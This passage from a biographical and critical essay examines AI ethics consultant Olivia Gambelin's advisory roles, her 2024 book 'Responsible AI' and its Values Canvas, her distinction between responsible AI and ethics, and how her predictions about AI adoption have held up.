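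A larger ethics team can make things worse if everyone else stops thinking about ethics. Ray Eitel-Porter, who led Accenture's work on responsible AI, told Kainos that this had happened at some large technology companies. Sweidan worries that the same could happen if ethics is left to a single chief officer. In the Kainos report, Nell Watson of the engineering body IEEE proposed placing an ethicist in each development team with a "red telephone" to top executives. The ethicist could then bypass a product manager facing a deadline, although the executives could still ignore the warning.

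Gambelin predicted in the same report that every company would employ an ethicist within five years. The report is undated but seems to come from about 2021 or 2022, so the five years are nearly over. Deng and colleagues confirm that specialist jobs in AI ethics have become more common, but they describe the teams as badly understaffed, so an ethicist in every company still seems far off.

Even an influential ethicist faces what some philosophers call the AI ethicist's dilemma, in which the best way to draw attention to a problem may strengthen the company that causes it. An ethicist who joins a large technology company gains access to its executives, but the company can then point to the ethicist as proof that it welcomes criticism. Ethicists who stay outside avoid this but risk being ignored.

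The dilemma is worst when the harm comes from the business model. An employee can get a biased feature fixed, but is unlikely to persuade a company that makes its money from advertising to stop collecting personal data. That usually takes laws and public pressure, and therefore critics who do not depend on the company. As a consultant, Gambelin was less dependent on any one company than an employee, since she could lose a client and keep working, but she still needed clients.

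### Editorial and advisory posts

*Brave* was published in *AI and Ethics*, a journal that promotes debate on the ethical, regulatory and policy consequences of AI, according to its *Aims and scope*. Gambelin's biography at Kogan Page lists her on the journal's founding editorial board. The board had around 100 members when the journal opened, according to the University of Sunderland's *Exploring the benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but joining it was still an early honour for someone who had finished a master's degree the year before.

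The Org goes further and describes her as involved in founding the journal. That overstates her role, unless it only means that she joined the first board. In the journal's opening editorial, *Past the tipping point?*, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty (2020) say they had been preparing the journal for at least five years, so the work was already under way when Gambelin was an undergraduate.

The board seat also affects how far readers can rely on *Brave*. The journal opened with two kinds of article, peer-reviewed research and "thought leadership" pieces by board members. *Brave* came out the day after the editorial and was probably a thought leadership piece. That format suits a preliminary definition drawn partly from conversations with colleagues, but if *Brave* was such a piece, its publication doesn't show that reviewers had tested the claim about bravery.

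Gambelin's biographies list five other posts.

| Organisation | What it does | Gambelin's post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Professional body for engineers, which also writes technical standards | Co-chair, AI Expert Network Criteria Committee | Kogan Page, AI Speakers Agency, The Org |
| Ethical AI Governance Group | Community of investors, founders and practitioners who share ways of governing AI | Advisory board member | Kogan Page, AI Speakers Agency, The Org |
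| Tech Scotland Advocates | Network that promotes Scotland's technology industry | Advisory board member | AI Speakers Agency, The Org |
| Save the Children US | Children's charity | Member, external ethics review committee | The Org |
| The Data Tank | Brussels non-profit that promotes responsible reuse of data | Strategic adviser | AI Speakers Agency |

The biographies don't give dates for these posts. The Org lists the IEEE, Tech Scotland Advocates and Save the Children roles as past, while Kogan Page describes the IEEE role as current. Gambelin probably supplied the information for all the biographies, so their agreement adds little evidence.

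The posts also differ as evidence of her standing. Gary Bernstein of Tech Scotland Advocates sat on the board of Ethical Intelligence, so her seat at Tech Scotland Advocates may owe something to that connection. The IEEE committee, judging by its name, sets the standard for admitting experts to a network, which is close to the vetting she did at her own firm. The Save the Children post is the most interesting in light of *Brave*, because ethics committees of this kind normally review research before it starts and can withhold approval. If this one did, its members had the formal power that many corporate ethicists lack.

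### Speaking and Women Shaping the Future of Responsible AI

Gambelin also speaks regularly in public. She gave a TEDx talk called "How Ethics Will Change the Future of Technology" and spoke at the 2024 Responsible AI Summit. AI Speakers Agency, which takes bookings for her, says AIM Research named her among its "AI Keynote Speakers to Watch in the U.S." that year. The agency does not explain how AIM Research chose the speakers. AIM Research belongs to the same group as Analytics India Magazine, which had already interviewed her. The listing is evidence that she was visible on the conference circuit, but not of the quality of her advice.

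In 2024 she also co-founded Women Shaping the Future of Responsible AI (WSFR.AI), which draws attention to the achievements of women in the field. Such publicity can help women find work and allies, but it offers less protection to those who challenge their employers. Several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues cited Timnit Gebru, a prominent Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported, as evidence of the risks they faced.

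## The 2024 book and the turn to AI strategy

Clients kept asking Gambelin where to start with responsible AI and what they were missing, so she wrote a book to answer them. Kogan Page published *Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization* in June 2024. That December, in Byford and Gambelin's third podcast conversation, she called it "a strategy book for good business in AI" and said it was mainly for business leaders who felt they had to adopt AI and were excited but slightly scared. She hoped that people working in the field would find it a well-organised account of what they already knew.

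The book has fourteen chapters in three parts, according to Perlego's e-book listing for *Responsible AI*. The first part explains how a company can define its values and fit them to its business objectives. One chapter, according to its title, gives five reasons not to invest in responsible AI and one reason to do so. The second part introduces a planning tool and has a chapter each on people, process and technology. The third covers how to carry out a strategy and who should be in charge of it. The case studies come from companies such as IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest.

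Much of the method depends on how a company defines its values. In an interview with Pondering AI, which Brapodd (2025) dates to 5 March 2025, Gambelin said that "we don't steal your data" is not a definition of privacy, because it covers perhaps 5% of the cases a company will meet. She recommends a "living" definition, which the company revises when a new case exposes a weakness. In larger companies, each department and product team should also work out what the company-wide definition means for its own work. An engineer may need to know how long to keep a customer's records, while a salesperson needs to know who may see them.

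### The Values Canvas

The planning tool is the Values Canvas, which Gambelin modelled on the Business Model Canvas, a template of nine areas for founders to consider when they start a company. Her version also has nine elements, three for each of the book's pillars. According to the *Values Canvas* page of her newsletter, In Pursuit of Good Tech, People covers who builds or uses the AI, Process covers how they do so, and Technology covers what they build or use. Each element is a need that a company's responsible AI work has to meet. The company writes down what it already does about each one and looks for gaps.

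Gambelin told Pondering AI that the People elements are "educate", "motivate" and "communicate". At a company that makes software for ranking job applicants, "educate" would mean teaching staff what fairness requires in recruitment. "Motivate" would mean rewarding them for acting on it, for example by including bias checks in their performance targets. "Communicate" would mean getting teams to share what they have learned. Gambelin had met people who spent six months looking for a solution that a colleague had already found a year before.

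One measure can cover all three elements. Gambelin suggested a quarterly workshop that teaches fairness, rewards new ways of reducing bias and leaves half the time for people to discuss their work. A small company might rely on that workshop alone, while a large one could afford a separate programme for each element.

Her advice on Process was to fit new routines to the way a company already makes decisions. If staff are used to deciding for themselves, they will probably ignore a rigid approval system, and an extra step in a tool they already use may work better. On Technology, Gambelin published a case study of "domain feedback" in *In Pursuit of Good Tech* in August 2024. The phrase probably refers to consulting people who know the field, a practice she had recommended to William Blair. Her example was a start-up that designs software for nurse practitioners and forgets to ask them what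 they need.

The Canvas is better for finding missing work than for judging the quality of work already done. A company that shows its staff a short video once a year can fill in "educate" and look as complete as one that trains its staff properly. The People elements also leave out authority, which the ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues lacked more than training or motivation. A company could address this omission under Process by writing down who may delay a launch.

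### Responsible AI without ethics

Gambelin distinguishes responsible AI from AI ethics. She told Byford that responsible AI is an umbrella term for good business practice with AI, such as getting models into use without wasting money or disrupting people's work. AI ethics is a discipline under that umbrella, in which a company works with chosen values, whether principles such as fairness or human qualities such as empathy and curiosity. She said every company needs responsible AI, but not all will take up ethics, and those that do gain a long-term advantage over competitors.

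Earlier in 2024 she had told William Blair that people in the field commonly accepted this division, but she drew the line slightly differently then. She said responsible AI was about how a company develops and runs AI, while ethics was about the design of the technology. Her December version put more emphasis on business.

The distinction helps Gambelin when a client is stuck on a moral dilemma. She sets the dilemma aside, sets up ordinary business practices, and returns to the dilemma once the company can act on a decision. For instance, managers who disagree about what makes hiring software fair may still agree to keep a record of its recommendations. The record could later show them which applicants the software tends to reject.

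Byford used the terms the other way round, with AI ethics as the wider one. He suspected that "responsible AI" had caught on because people are "allergic to the word ethics". Gambelin said she liked his version and did not dispute it.

The choice of words is partly a matter of taste, but Gambelin's definition has a problem that Byford's avoids. In one answer she said that responsible AI means not "messing up parts of society and humanity" and that a company can do it "without ever touching ethics". Nobody can decide what counts as messing up society without relying on values. Suppose the ranking software is reliable, saves money and breaks no law, but marks down applicants who live far from the office, most of whom are poor. The software passes as good business practice, but whether it harms society is an ethical question. If companies can skip that question and still call themselves responsible,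 they can use the label for ethics washing.

### Preventing harm and guiding design

A company that takes up ethics can use its values to prevent harm or to guide design. Gambelin calls these the risk and innovation approaches, and she explained both to Byford using privacy as an example. A team taking the risk approach asks how users' data might leak and how to stop it. A team taking the innovation approach asks how to design for privacy and whether the product could give users a new idea of what privacy means.

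The toothbrushing program from her student days shows the difference. To prevent harm, its makers could encrypt the records of when people brush their teeth and limit which employees can open them. To design for privacy, they could have each user's phone analyse the records and send the dentist only a suggested appointment time. The second design also prevents leaks, because the company never holds the records, but a team that thinks only about guarding a database may overlook it.

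Gambelin gave a similar example on Pondering AI about a banking app and people's control over their money. A team focused on protection restricts where financial information can go, while one designing for control might add a reminder system that the customer sets up and can question, like a financial adviser inside the app.

Gambelin told William Blair that clients in finance, health and media mostly ask about risk, while those in creative or lightly regulated fields want to turn a value such as privacy into a selling point. In December 2024 she said that a mature company balances the two aims. By March 2025 she had dropped the idea of a balance and said that companies should pursue both, usually starting with risk. She compared starting with risk to plugging the holes in a water tank before filling it.

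Starting with risk makes sense for a product people already use, since any leak is hurting them now. It is less convincing for a new product. The makers of the toothbrushing program could spend months securing a central database and then discover that a better design would not have needed one.

### Bad values and manipulation

Byford asked whether a company could follow the method with values that are bad for society. Gambelin agreed that it could, but thought this much less likely if the company defined its values and tested them internally and with outsiders. She considered it a bigger mistake to say "we're good people" and never name any values. In her view, a poor choice is usually not "strategically" right for the company, its market or the society it serves.

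The outside test is the strongest part of this reply, because it gives people who would be harmed by a value a chance to object. But she lists the company, its market and society together without explaining what to do when they conflict. If a lender and its customers both value speed, speed would be strategically right for the business, even though instant loans harm some customers by leaving them in debt they cannot repay.

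Byford also worried that companies could use the method to manipulate people. His example was user experience design, which began as a way to involve people in designing products but has since helped companies keep them hooked. Gambelin replied that any process can be corrupted and that she was not writing for people with bad intentions. She also thought manipulation fails in the long run, and said that among the youngest generations "no one uses Facebook anymore". She said it was "not my job to catch the ill actors" and left that to regulators and non-profits.

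That division of labour is reasonable, since no strategy book can stop a determined cheat. It doesn't fully answer Byford, though, because his designers were employees of ordinary companies, not cheats, and those companies gradually turned the designers' skills to profit. Regulators can do little about manipulation that is legal, and Gambelin herself regards the law as only a minimum.

Her prediction that manipulation will fail is also doubtful. Young people who leave Facebook may move to another app that uses the same techniques. Gambelin herself had given William Blair a better counterexample. She said Instagram had spent at least five years testing ways to hide the number of likes, but engagement dropped whenever it did. By her account, a feature the company knew to be harmful had lasted because it worked commercially.

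### Awards and readers

The book won a bronze award for science and technology in the 2024 INDIES, which Foreword Reviews, the awarding body, confirms on its *Responsible AI* page. The publisher's description on Perlego also lists an Independent Press Award, a bronze medal in the Axiom Business Book Awards, and finalist places in the business technology category of the American Book Fest's Best Book Awards 2024 and in the 2025 International Book Awards. Publishers commonly enter their own books for such awards, so the results show that judges preferred it to other entries but give little idea of how it compares with books that weren't entered.

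The book seems to have no independent reviews. Foreword Reviews printed the publisher's description alongside the award. The endorsements on the *Human Values + Artificial Intelligence* page of Gambelin's site are mostly from people who heard her speak or worked with her. Byford called the book enjoyable, but he works in the same field and had read only half of it.

Gambelin told Byford that the book was selling well, without giving a figure, and that it had few Amazon reviews because her readers dislike Amazon. This explanation fits people who work in responsible AI better than the business leaders she said she wrote the book for. If the explanation is right, the book may have sold mainly to people who already agreed with it.

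### From designing AI to adopting it

Generative AI changed Gambelin's work. In 2020 she concentrated on design, helping teams decide what an AI system should do before they built it. Then a few large companies released general-purpose products, and clients began asking how to use them. She told Byford that people suddenly treated her as an expert in AI because she understood the technology. She also realised that hardly any companies had been using AI in 2020, though she had assumed they all were.

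By the end of 2024, most of her work was on company-wide plans for adopting AI, often in sensitive markets where a mistake could end up in the news. She had come to think that how people use a system usually matters more than the technology. A company that buys a chatbot can decide which jobs to give it, test it on those jobs and refuse to use it for the rest, even though it cannot change how the chatbot's maker trained it.

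Gambelin expected companies with good practices for adopting AI to influence how it is designed, because they would demand better products from their suppliers. She told Pondering AI about a supplier that lost a contract because it would not share its responsible AI policy, which it called proprietary. A customer can reject a supplier when it has others to choose from, but it has less influence over the few companies that make the largest models, unless many customers ask for the same thing.

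The services on her website reflect the same shift. *Packaged Services* lists three programmes, each lasting three to twelve months. "Enable" helps a company choose uses for AI, list the features it needs and prepare its staff. "Align" defines the company's values, compares its practices with the Values Canvas and produces a plan. "Innovate" looks for needs that competitors have missed and designs a product around them. The published description of "Enable" doesn't mention values or ethics, so a client could apparently buy responsible AI without AI ethics, which is consistent with Gambelin's distinction between the two. She may well still raise ethical questions during the work.

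The page also advertises that "Align" can increase the potential return on investment in AI by up to 28%, without naming a source. Gambelin had earlier made a different claim with the same number, telling William Blair that MIT and the consultancy BCG had found that responsible AI practices reduce the failure rate of AI by 28%. If 90 out of 100 projects fail, cutting failures by 28% leaves about 65 failures and raises the number of successes from 10 to about 35, but the effect on returns depends on what each project costs and earns. The original finding may also partly reflect good management, since well-run companies are more likely both to have such practices and to finish their projects.

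### "AI strategist" and "over a decade"

*Meet Olivia*, on Olivia Gambelin's website, now introduces her as "an AI strategist". In October 2025, Jacob Ward's podcast *The Rip Current* still called her an AI ethics consultant. "Strategist" describes the adoption work more accurately and avoids the word that Byford thought put companies off.

According to her website, she advises on AI policy and regulation in Brussels. But she told Byford that she was "not much of a compliance and policy person" and worked alongside specialists who were. She welcomed the EU's AI Act mainly because it created a market for their work and left her free to concentrate on strategy.

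In an undated podcast introduction, SOUR credits her with "over a decade" of helping leaders of Fortune 500 companies adopt AI ethically. The dates don't support this. Even if the podcast came out in December 2026, Ethical Intelligence was only seven and a half years old by then, and a decade earlier she was an undergraduate. Her early jobs at Silicon Valley start-ups might bring her experience in technology to a decade, but they didn't involve advising large companies on ethics. The mistake may be the podcast's rather than hers.

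### Research for another book

Gambelin has been working on a different question for her next book. She told Pondering AI that she now asks how AI could help its users live by their values, whereas people usually ask how to give AI human values. Her main example is curiosity. A program that recommends random subjects looks curious, but human curiosity also involves being comfortable with uncertainty and wanting to study something in depth. She would rather design a program that makes its user more curious.

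The idea has an advantage over the usual approach because a designer can observe whether users ask more questions or explore a subject further, without deciding whether a machine can be curious. But it also creates a new risk that a product meant to change people's character could manipulate them, as Byford feared, unless they have chosen the change.

Her newsletter covered related subjects in late 2024 and 2025, including imagination, wellbeing and the use of language models to deepen education. She does not seem to have published a second book by December 2026, and in March 2025 she said she did not yet have the answers.

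Her other public statements have become more critical of the industry. According to the notes to an undated episode of the *Watson-Howland Podcast*, she thinks Silicon Valley has become "stale" and companies now mostly make small improvements to existing products. On *The Rip Current* she discussed techno-solutionism (the belief that technology can fix any problem) and the difficulty of working with a client when one enthusiast wants to go too far too fast. She still sells ethics as a commercial advantage. On her newsletter's services page, she tells companies that they have a "clarity problem" rather than an AI problem, and that decisions based on values are "insanely good for business".

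### The December 2024 predictions

Byford predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, would be the next big development, and Gambelin agreed. They were right, though she pictured agents mainly as an easy way to talk to a computer, like Siri or Alexa. Agents can now do long technical tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Gambelin had said that she would probably need months with ChatGPT just to learn what to ask before it could help her code a website. That example is now out of date, although expertise still helps people judge the result.

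She also expected development to move from giant general models to narrow ones, which companies would build on their own data for specific tasks. She thought these would be more accurate and private and use less energy. She was right that a few providers would dominate the large models, but those providers have kept improving them, and general models have become much cheaper to use. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). This weakens the financial case for a narrow model, but a hospital or bank may still want one to keep its data private.

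Her statement that "companies have to use" AI was too broad. She added that companies that didn't hire someone to lead their AI work would be left behind within a year. Two years later, only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, where her statement is closer to true. Most US businesses are small, so the overall figure is also a poor guide to the large companies she often advises.
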